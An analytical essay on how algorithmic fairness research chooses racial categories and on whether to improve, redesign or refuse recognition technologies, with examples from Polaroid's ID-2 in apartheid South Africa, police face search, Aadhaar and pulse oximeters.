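Choosing the wrong measure can hide part of a disparity. Suppose store guards stop 30 percent of customers who look Latino to them and 10 percent of customers who look white. Of 100 customers who call themselves Latino, 60 look Latino to the guards and 40 look white. The guards stop 18 of the 60 and 4 of the 40, or 22 percent overall. An auditor who groups customers by how they describe themselves will find a gap of 12 points, although the gap is 20 points when customers are grouped by how they look to the guards.

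A person's recorded race can also change. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which Americans who lost a job or went to prison became more likely to identify with a darker racial group. If so, race is partly a result of the outcomes that researchers use it to explain. Benthall and Haynes also cite this research but note that other scholars attribute the pattern to measurement error.

Hanna and colleagues also objected to the metrics. They wrote that group fairness seeks "sameness across groups without regard for the difference between the groups." In the loan example, the lender could reach demographic parity by approving 20 more Black applicants, but at least 14 of them would default, which could ruin their credit. Equal approval rates would not change whatever had made repayment harder for them.

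They wanted researchers to keep recording race, since disparities would otherwise be harder to detect. They asked researchers to explain which categories they used and who assigned people to them, to match the measure to the process under study, and to collect several measures where possible. They also asked for research on racism instead of race. They cite as a model a study by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 places where police used prediction software. In nine of them, the software drew on records from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. The study found this serious fault in the data without sorting anyone by race. Finally, they wanted studies to begin with the injustices that the people affected describe.

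Some of these requests are much easier to meet than others. Researchers can report who assigned the labels in one sentence, but collecting three measures of race from every loan applicant is expensive, and many researchers work with data somebody else gathered. Critics of group fairness also offer no replacement metric, so an engineer who accepts their criticism must still decide whether a program is good enough to release.

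### Measuring segregation instead

Benthall and Haynes had proposed a more radical change. They thought that a program that ignores race will learn existing inequality from its data, while one that uses racial labels will reinforce categories that Americans developed to rank people. In their view, segregation maintains those categories because people classify bodies by race, sort them into different neighborhoods and schools, and then treat the unequal results as evidence that the categories are real.

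A common measure of segregation is the dissimilarity index,

*D* = ½ × Σ |*w*ᵢ ÷ *W* − *b*ᵢ ÷ *B*|,

where *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in district *i*, and *W* and *B* are the totals for the city. If 80 of a city's 100 white residents and 20 of its 100 Black residents live in the north, and everyone else lives in the south, *D* is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. The formula works only if the analyst already knows everyone's race.

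Benthall and Haynes wanted to find the dividing line without that knowledge. Their program would add up the features of each district's residents, covering appearance, social class and national origin. It would then use principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the combination of features that differs most between districts. It would score each person on that combination and use a cutoff to split people into groups that could replace race in column *A*. The method would not impose American categories on other countries, and it might reveal a segregated group that no law yet recognizes.

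They had not built or tested it. Hanna and colleagues agreed with their diagnosis but thought it would be "a grave error" to replace racial categories in this way, because people would still treat one another according to race, whatever groups the program used. They added that a measure based on neighborhoods might not suit courts or employment, and that people would read the new groups as races anyway, as customers of genetic ancestry tests do with their results.

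A simplified example supports the objection about context. Suppose the method gives one point each for dark skin, low income and foreign birth, and puts anyone with two or more points in the segregated group. A well-paid Black lawyer born in Chicago gets one point, so she is placed in the other group, but an employer who dislikes Black applicants would still reject her. The method would also require data on everyone's appearance, perhaps from photographs, and people with reason to fear surveillance may not want to supply it.

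### Critical race theory and computing

The "critical race" in the title of Hanna and colleagues' paper refers to critical race theory, a school of American legal scholarship that treats racism as an ordinary feature of institutions rather than a series of exceptional acts. The same year, *Critical Race Theory for HCI*, by Ogbonnaya-Ogburu, Smith and colleagues, applied the theory to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them.

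According to a summary from DUB (2020), a design and computing group at the University of Washington, racism pervades everyday technical systems, and the field is prone to "interest convergence", in which inclusion advances only when it also benefits people in power. The idea comes from the legal scholar Derrick Bell. Kodak's behavior fits this pattern, since the company heard complaints from Black parents but changed its film for chocolate and furniture companies. Interest convergence is one of the more testable ideas in this literature, because researchers could check whether companies repair faults sooner when large customers complain.

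Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues also told stories from their own experience, a method that critical race theorists use to challenge assumptions the majority doesn't notice. A story can show researchers where to look, as Buolamwini's account of the white mask did. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, Watson-Daniels (2024) supports using such stories but warns against assuming that every researcher of color is an expert on racism, since many have trained only in computing.

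The practical demands were that every study in the field pay attention to race and that researchers try to involve underrepresented minorities in all their activities. In an interview with the University of Michigan School of Information, Ogbonnaya-Ogburu recommended starting by listening, acting and regularly evaluating anti-racist initiatives. Three years later, Northeastern University's systematic review *Why, When and From Whom* reported that the field still lacked guidelines on when, why and how to record participants' race.

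### How researchers choose their categories

The most detailed count is *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023), which examined 60 papers on race and fairness from 2018 to 2020, the first three years of the field's main conference, now called FAccT. Most of this criticism was only beginning to appear in those years. Of the 60 papers, 24 discussed race without using categories, 12 left the categories abstract for a later user to fill in, and 24 used specific ones. The table shows which categories the last 24 papers used, with some papers counted more than once.

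| Categories | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black and white | 11 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| White and non-white | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The plainest form of white baseline, which merges everyone else into a single group, was therefore rare. Comparing only Black and white people was much more common, and reflects the history of racism in the United States. But this comparison leaves out all other groups, so it could not have revealed the problem in the hiring example.

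Only nine of the 24 papers, including *Gender Shades*, gave any reason for their categories. In other papers, the reason was sometimes purely technical. Friedler and colleagues, who compared several fairness algorithms, coded the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0 because some of the algorithms could handle only two values. Another paper used the first two-valued column in its dataset as a substitute for sensitive traits because it had no data on them. Even perfect results on such a column would reveal nothing about race.

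Only three of the 24 papers disclosed how they had classified multiracial people, and each did it differently. The choice of classification can change the result of an audit. Suppose an employer selects 52 of 100 white applicants, 40 of 100 Black applicants, and 30 of 50 applicants with one Black and one white parent. If the auditor leaves out the multiracial applicants, the ratio of Black to white selection rates is 0.77, and the employer fails the four-fifths test. Counting them as Black raises the Black selection rate to 46.7 percent and the ratio to 0.90, so the employer passes. Governments can also exploit this choice. In a summary of the study, Abdu (2023) describes a recent effort in Louisiana to weaken Black voting power by reclassifying multiracial Black residents as non-Black.

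Abdu coded the papers alone, and the study covers one conference. Later work suggests that habits have been slow to change, though none of it repeats these counts. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, reports that researchers discuss racial diversity more often but still pay little attention to justifying their categories. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) reviews 280 experiments in 142 publications and finds that researchers widely excluded minorities while preparing their data. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025), a position paper, makes nearly the same demand in its title as Hanna and colleagues did five years earlier.

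The largest and newest survey, Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of AI ethics papers that focused on race rose from 17 to 69 a year. But the total number of AI ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 a year, so the share focused on race stayed between 5 and 7 percent. More than half of the race-focused papers appeared at three specialist ethics conferences, which published only 2.5 percent of the papers in the survey.

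Of the 254 race-focused papers, 137 referred only to racial or ethnic minorities in general, while 77 named Black or African-diaspora communities. The word "minorities" defines people by contrast with a majority that usually goes unnamed, much as the linguists' marked terms do. However, abstracts are short, and many of these papers may list the groups in full later on. Silva and Oduro also found that only eight of 2,182 papers on AI safety mentioned race. They acknowledge that this is partly because they classified most research on social bias as ethics rather than safety.

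### From "racism" to "bias"

Watson-Daniels uses the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's concept of "color-blind racism" to explain why the critique has had so little effect on practice. Bonilla-Silva used the term for ways of making racial inequality seem reasonable without expressing hostility. He identified four: appealing to equal opportunity in the abstract while ignoring who has had opportunities, describing segregation as natural, blaming inequality on a group's culture, and conceding that racism exists but saying it no longer matters much.

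Watson-Daniels finds similar habits in fairness research. Researchers whose work was prompted by racism write about "bias", a word that could also refer to a statistical error. A question about whether a medical program discriminates against Black patients may become one about whether taking race into account is unfair to white patients. The meaning of "intersectionality" has also changed. Legal scholars used the term for the particular discrimination that Black women face, which courts had missed by considering race and sex separately. In computer science it often means checking every combination of race and gender, and researchers then debate whether there are too many combinations to compute.

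These examples are persuasive about particular words, but Watson-Daniels does not count how often the shift occurs. As Watson-Daniels acknowledges, "bias" is the right word for work that covers age, disability and gender as well as race. A researcher who asks whether a program may lawfully use race is not necessarily changing the subject, since a company may need the answer before it can correct a disparity.

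### Citing Benjamin and using her argument

A paper can cite Benjamin without basing its methods on her work. Hanna and colleagues use her word "overserved" to describe most people in their own field, and cite her for the idea that race works as a technology. The word is a useful reminder of who gets to choose the categories, but their advice on measurement comes from sociology and public health and would be the same without her book. Watson-Daniels summarizes the New Jim Code and says that turning its central ideas into scientific questions is "non-trivial", partly because the book covers subjects ranging from robots to risk scores.

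Other researchers use a version of Benjamin's argument without citing her. Abdu and colleagues trace the white/not-white split to software that accepts only two values, a default that could arise without anyone intending it. Silva and Oduro rely on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, whose argument is very close to Benjamin's first premise. Wynter argued that Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he were humanity in general.

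The clearest application of her third premise, that an unnoticed norm can enter a design as neutral, is a study of the single standard that has replaced race-based ones in lung tests, Adibi and Sadatsafavi's *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026). In the earlier lung example, the older values were 4.25 liters for a Black man and 5 for a white man, a gap of 0.75 liters. The single standard of 4.7 liters closes 0.45 liters of that gap. It therefore treats 60 percent of the gap as the result of pollution, dangerous work and other harmful conditions, and the rest as normal. Using American survey data, Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that the real standard amounts to assuming about 62 percent, although people often describe it as making no such assumption. Nobody knows the true figure, but doctors can now debate it openly.

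Work like this requires knowledge from both medicine and computer science, but researchers in the two fields seldom cite each other. Adibi and Sadatsafavi found that only 519 of 39,203 citations in FAccT papers from 2022 to 2024 went to medical journals. None of seven major documents from medical societies on race in clinical formulas cited a FAccT paper.

### The case for fixed categories

People who audit products or enforce the law can object that they need stable categories. A court cannot apply the four-fifths rule to groups whose boundaries shift with the context, and a regulator who redraws them every year can't tell whether a company has improved. Finer categories also weaken the evidence. If a program selects 90 of 200 Black applicants, the margin of error on its 45 percent rate is about 7 percentage points. If an auditor splits the applicants into four groups of 50, each group's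 margin is about 14 points, enough to obscure most of the differences she is looking for.

Dropping a category such as race can also hurt the people it describes. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that two medical societies kept race in their calculators, one for chest surgery and one for bone fractures, because removing it would have made the calculators disproportionately less accurate for underserved groups.

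Hanna and colleagues accept that audits need categories, but they argue that an auditor can hold a category fixed without treating it as a fact of nature, as long as she explains where it came from. Official categories have changed over time. In 1960 the US Census began to let people state their own race instead of having an interviewer decide, and in 1997 the government revised its 1977 list of standard categories. Abdu's counts also suggest that legal needs do not explain researchers' choice of categories. If they did, the 24 papers should have used a few official schemes, but they used 14 different ones, none of which matched the census.

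Many companies have no data on their users' race. Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, in *Imperfect Inferences*, describe a dispute over whether companies should guess it to look for discrimination. Skeptics say the guesses are inaccurate, the categories are badly conceived, and the results may encourage small adjustments where larger changes are necessary. Asking people directly has drawbacks too, and Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe risks to both individuals and whole communities from collecting such data. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that developers who decide which variables stand in for race are taking over a judgment that used to belong to courts, and that no purely technical method can make it for them.

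For an ordinary hiring audit, the two sides disagree less than their theories suggest. An auditor can use the legal categories, report who assigned them and how she counted multiracial applicants, and repeat the comparison with each large group as the baseline. In the example with rates of 50, 60 and 45 percent, this takes a few more divisions and reveals the failure that doesn't appear when white applicants are the baseline.

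## Better recognition or none: the dispute over remedies

An audit can show that a company's product fails one group more often than another, but the company still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a landlord installs a lock that uses a camera to recognize tenants, and it often fails to recognize Black tenants. Supporters of inclusion would collect more pictures of dark-skinned faces, recalibrate the camera and test the lock on every group. Supporters of redesign would let the tenants decide what the entrance should do and what counts as working. Supporters of refusal would reject facial recognition and keep using ordinary keys.

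Inclusion is a remedy only if people are better off when the machine recognizes them. Redesign works only if the people affected get real power over the system rather than just being consulted. Refusal makes sense only if a system does more harm than good even when it works, and if somebody can stop it.

A landlord in Brooklyn dropped such a plan in 2019 after tenants objected. Buolamwini devotes one chapter of her memoir, *Unmasking AI*, to the tenants and another to the costs of inclusion and exclusion. Her work on error rates is therefore not a plea for recognizing everyone everywhere.

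### A camera that photographed dark skin well

The usual example of better recognition making people worse off is the Polaroid ID-2, an identity card system that went on sale in late 1966. It had two cameras, one for the person and one for their written details. After 45 seconds the operator could press the two pictures together and seal them in plastic. According to Jelonnek's *Polaroid in Südafrika* (2019), Polaroid advertised up to 200 cards an hour and called them the most tamper-proof yet devised. By 1968, 325 American colleges used the system, and several states made driver's licenses with it.

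The ID-2 also had a button that boosted the flash. Zoé Samudzi, in The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way* (2019), puts the boost at 42 percent and says it matched the extra light that darker skin absorbs. No single figure could match every dark skin tone, so the button may just have added half a stop of exposure. A full stop doubles the light, and half a stop multiplies it by √2, an increase of about 41 percent.

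In South Africa, Black people over sixteen had to carry a passbook with their photograph, fingerprints, address and employer's name. Without the employer's signature, they could not stay in a "white" area for more than 72 hours. Thompson, in *The Labour of Solidarity*, cites a 1971 newspaper report that about 44,000 people, half of the country's prisoners, were in jail for breaking the pass laws.

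Both Samudzi and Benjamin (2019), in *Coded Exposure*, state as fact that the government used the ID-2 for these passbooks, but the evidence is less certain. Jelonnek looked for a passbook that matched the ID-2's format or lamination and found none. In April 1971, ten Polaroid employees wrote to the magazine *Physics Today* that nobody had ever taken a passbook photograph with the system. They counted 65 units sold in South Africa, 52 to private firms and 13 to the military. But they reported that a tenth of passbook photographs were taken on Polaroid film with other cameras.

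The small number of machines doesn't settle the matter. Science Friday's *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid's Role In Apartheid South Africa* says the passbooks controlled the movement of 15 million people. At 200 cards an hour, the 13 military units could in theory have photographed all of them in 721 eight-hour days. The missing passbook is better evidence, though a search of South African archives might find one.

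Even if the government used other cameras, the example shows why it is wrong to assume that recognition helps. A clear photograph would help a man wrongly accused of carrying someone else's passbook, but it would help the police far more. Jelonnek describes how people forged and altered their passbooks, and reported so many lost that the office in charge could no longer cope. The lamination also came apart. A tamper-proof card would have prevented some of these ways of evading the pass system, in a country where the average pass trial lasted about a minute.

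### What the Polaroid workers asked for

In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at Polaroid's headquarters in Massachusetts, and Ken Williams, a photographer there, noticed an identity card on a bulletin board with a colleague's face, an African name and the words "Department of South Africa". According to the photography scholar Jovonna Jones, neither had known that the company did business there. They read up on South Africa's pass laws and founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. The group turned the company's selling point against it in a flyer that read, "Polaroid imprisons Black people in just 60 seconds."

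The movement wanted Polaroid to stop the sales, publicly denounce apartheid and give its South African profits to African liberation movements. It made no demand about how well the cameras worked.

Polaroid replied that it had not sold identification equipment to the government for the apartheid program, though it had sold some to the army and air force. Williams lost his job that October. He said the company had threatened him and let him go, while Polaroid said he had resigned. In November, Polaroid announced in newspaper advertisements that a committee of its employees, "Black and white, women and men", would look for the best solution for Black South Africans.

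That committee illustrates how redesign can fail. Polaroid drew the members from its own staff, so the people who had to carry passbooks had no vote. The company then kept selling in South Africa and began what it called an experiment, with better pay and conditions for the Black employees of its distributor there, Frank & Hirsch. Hunter and Williams testified against Polaroid at the United Nations on February 3, 1971, and the company fired Hunter a week later.

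At a congressional hearing that year, a Polaroid vice president conceded that anyone who already owned an ID-2 could get film for it indirectly, so ending sales to the government would achieve little. This argument suited a company that wanted to stay, but it also explains why supporters of refusal want to act before a system is sold.

Polaroid left South Africa in 1977. Jones writes that the movement won, but Jelonnek writes that the group's activity faded after the dismissals and that Polaroid stopped its deliveries only when evidence emerged that Frank & Hirsch was selling Polaroid products to the government. The campaign and the evidence probably both mattered, since the workers had made such sales a scandal before anyone could prove them. Leaving also cost Polaroid fairly little, as Thompson puts its profits in South Africa at about $300,000 a year.

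### The case for staying unrecognized

The programmer Nabil Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, made a similar argument about software. He sympathized with Buolamwini over her experience with the white mask, but objected because of who would use a system that worked. About half of American adults were already in a police face recognition database, and Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people who protested the death of Freddie Gray. Hassein expected that those in charge of any large system would "predominantly be our oppressors", and saw no reason to help them. He suggested demanding a ban on police use and developing ways to defeat the software, such as glasses that obscure the wearer's face.

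He wanted Black communities to design and run their own technology, and thought this would require a socialist society. A reader who doesn't share his politics can still accept his narrower point that people should ask who will control a system before they help improve it.

The inclusion side's best argument about policing is that more accurate software would mean fewer wrongful arrests. Samudzi replies that American prisons serve less to hold the right people than to maintain "a giant labor pool" for companies and individuals. This claim is the weakest part of her essay. Benjamin (2019), who shares much of her outlook, notes in *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice* that private firms employ less than 0.5 percent of American prisoners. Samudzi doesn't need the claim, because software that never made a mistake would still let police track down Black people for minor offenses that they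 ignore in white neighborhoods.

NIST's mugshot tests are evidence against treating poor recognition as a kind of cover, as Hassein and Samudzi both do. A program gives cover when it misses people, but the programs NIST tested missed Black people least often and gave them more false matches than white people. Such a program would find a wanted Black man at least as reliably as a wanted white man, and would more often produce a false match as well. Bad lighting or Hassein's glasses can still hide a face. But leaving a biased program in use would give Black people little privacy and more false accusations, so the argument for refusal supports a ban much better than it supports leaving the faults unfixed.

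A stronger reason to be wary of better software is that police may use it more. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches a year, and 20 of them lead officers to an innocent Black person's door. If the supplier then cuts the error rate to a quarter, and the force, thinking the software is now safe, runs 10,000 searches a year, officers will visit 50 innocent Black people instead of 20.

Some evidence suggests that police trust facial recognition software too much. Johnson and Johnson (2023), in *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can't Tell Black People Apart*, report that agencies using the software arrest Black people disproportionately, and they blame this partly on a belief that the programs are infallible. Their comparison can't prove that the software caused the disparity, because agencies that buy it may differ from the rest in other ways. They see value in the technology but think no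 improvement could rule out racial profiling.

Buolamwini, whom Benjamin quotes, asks what will happen to innocent people if nobody improves facial recognition systems and the police keep using them. Damien Williams, in *Fitting the description*, first asks whether anyone should develop such systems at all. Much of the disagreement is about whether a ban is politically possible. Improving the software may make a ban harder to win, but if a ban is not possible, refusing to improve the software leaves innocent people exposed to errors that engineers could have fixed.

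### When the harm is being missed

Refusing the technology does little for a patient whose pulse oximeter misses a dangerous fall in oxygen. A correct reading gives nobody new power over her, and doctors can't treat a problem they don't know about. Refusal also has little to offer people who choose to buy a product. Benjamin describes a phone that the Chinese company Tecno Mobile advertised in sub-Saharan Africa for its pictures of dark-skinned people in low light. Its customers wanted good photographs of themselves and were free not to use the phone.

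Identity checks are harder to judge. India's Aadhaar program gives residents a 12-digit number tied to their biometric records, and people need it to apply for hundreds of welfare programs. Benjamin warns that inclusion is often "a form of unwanted exposure", but in the same chapter she cites reports that children went without school lunches because the system could not authenticate them.

Better scanners would help, but so might a change in the rules. If 100,000 families in a district collected food rations and the scanners rejected 2 percent of them, 2,000 families would go without food. Scanners that rejected 0.2 percent would reduce that number to 200. If shopkeepers could check a printed list whenever a scan failed, almost every family could eat, even with the old scanners. The list would also let through some of the duplicate claims that Aadhaar is supposed to prevent. Supporters of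 redesign would say that the families should help decide how to weigh preventing duplicate claims against missed meals.

A perfect scanner would also leave other objections unanswered. People who don't want to give the government their fingerprints would still have to do so or lose their benefits. The writer Arundhati Roy, whom Benjamin quotes, fears that digital records will turn slum dwellers and people without land records "from illegitimate to illegal". And when a woman's fingerprint is matched so that she can collect her rations, the state can also learn where she collected them.

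### Abolitionist tools

Benjamin's position lies between redesign and refusal. Her category of technological benevolence includes products that, she writes in *The New Jim Code*, "aim to fix racial bias but end up doing the opposite". She contrasts these with abolitionist tools, which include any technology or practice that helps people resist systems she considers unjust. The name refers to both the campaign against slavery and the present movement to shift money from prisons and police to schools, jobs and health care.

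Her main example is Appolition, an app that converts users' spare change into bail for people who can't afford it. Kortney Ziegler, a Black trans developer, proposed it on Twitter in July 2017 and launched it that November with Tiffany Mikell. By the time Benjamin wrote, it had raised $230,000, and the local groups it funds had freed over 65 people. At a conference in 2018, audience members objected that the app was sending more money into the prison system. Ziegler answered that the money comes back when a case ends, so the same donation can free someone else.

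Promise, a company in which the rapper Jay-Z invested, sells counties an alternative to jailing people before trial. It tracks them through an app and GPS and charges the county $17 per person a day, while a place in jail can cost $200 a day. Benjamin grants that constant surveillance is arguably better than a cell, but she objects that the app makes it easier to send people back to jail for technical violations and extends the jail's control into everyday life.

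Whether Promise does harm depends on where the people it tracks would otherwise be. It greatly benefits those who would have been in jail, but it adds tracking for those whom a judge would have released without monitoring. A county could find out which case is more common by comparing judges' decisions before and after it signed a contract with Promise.

Benjamin also makes a broader demand, which she takes from prison abolitionists, that communities have "the power to shape the programs and institutions" around them. This is more than most companies mean by consultation, and it is harder to arrange because residents disagree. Some Black residents want more policing, for example, so someone still has to decide who speaks for a neighborhood.

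### What companies and lawmakers tried

Attempts to collect more varied data have sometimes done harm themselves. In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors gathering face scans for Google had targeted homeless people in Atlanta, offering them $5 gift cards. Some workers said managers had told them to seek out people with dark skin and to hide the fact that they were recording faces. Google had the reasonable aim of making its phones unlock as reliably for dark-skinned owners as for others. It suspended the project after the report.

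Benjamin gives a much larger example, in which Zimbabwe's government agreed to let a Chinese company use the faces of millions of Zimbabweans to improve its software, in return for surveillance technology. She calls this "neocolonial extraction" because the citizens had no rights over the data or anything the company built with it. She also warns that the deal would help Chinese officials criminalize Black people more effectively, in China and elsewhere.

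In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies distanced themselves from police use of face recognition, as Science Friday's *Protests Shine Light On Facial Recognition Tech Problems* (2020) recounts. IBM said it would stop its research, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until a federal law governed it. Amazon made its pause indefinite in 2021, and Microsoft added a similar ban to the terms of its Azure OpenAI service in 2024. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it had sounded, since in 2023 the company accepted a contract from Britain's Home Office for a biometrics platform that included face matching.

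These decisions removed three famous suppliers from part of the market, but police could still buy from Clearview AI, NEC or Cognitec. A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it wants.

A law applies to every supplier, but lawmakers can later loosen or repeal it. San Francisco barred its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition in 2019. In 2020 Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. New Orleans banned police use the same year, then loosened the ban in 2022 amid concern about violent crime. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. It also prohibits live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in certain serious crimes.

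### Who benefits if the error rate falls to zero?

One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine the system makes no errors for any group and ask who would be better off.

| System without errors | Effect on the person it measures | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse oximeter | Gets oxygen when she needs it | Treats the right patients |
| Phone lock | Can open her own phone | Sells a better phone |
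| Fingerprint check for rations | Collects her food | Stops duplicate claims and can follow her movements |
| Police face search | Avoids a wrongful arrest if innocent | Can identify suspects, and also protesters |
| Passbook check | Avoids a mistaken arrest but may still have to leave the city | Enforces the pass laws on everyone |

The oximeter and the phone lock are good candidates for inclusion, because the person measured gets most of the benefit. Nobody should have improved the passbook. For rations and police searches, the answer depends on rules outside the software, which a legislature can change without anyone altering the program. If police may search only for suspects in violent crimes, an accurate program helps victims, many of them Black, and spares innocent people. If they may also search for everyone at a demonstration, each gain in accuracy reduces protesters' anonymity.

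The comparison leaves out how a company achieves its accuracy. Google's phone lock does well in the table, but that doesn't excuse deceiving homeless people to build it. The test also doesn't apply to an image generator asked for "a person", since no picture of a person would be an error. The dispute over Google's failed correction of Gemini was about what users should see.

It can also make a system that cannot work look useful. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began a pilot project that used DNA tests and chemical analysis of hair and nails to check whether asylum seekers who said they were from Somalia were actually from Kenya. A perfect test would have helped genuine Somali refugees whom officials did not believe, but none was available. The geneticist David Balding pointed out that many national borders split ethnic groups, so genes could not show which side of a border a person came from.
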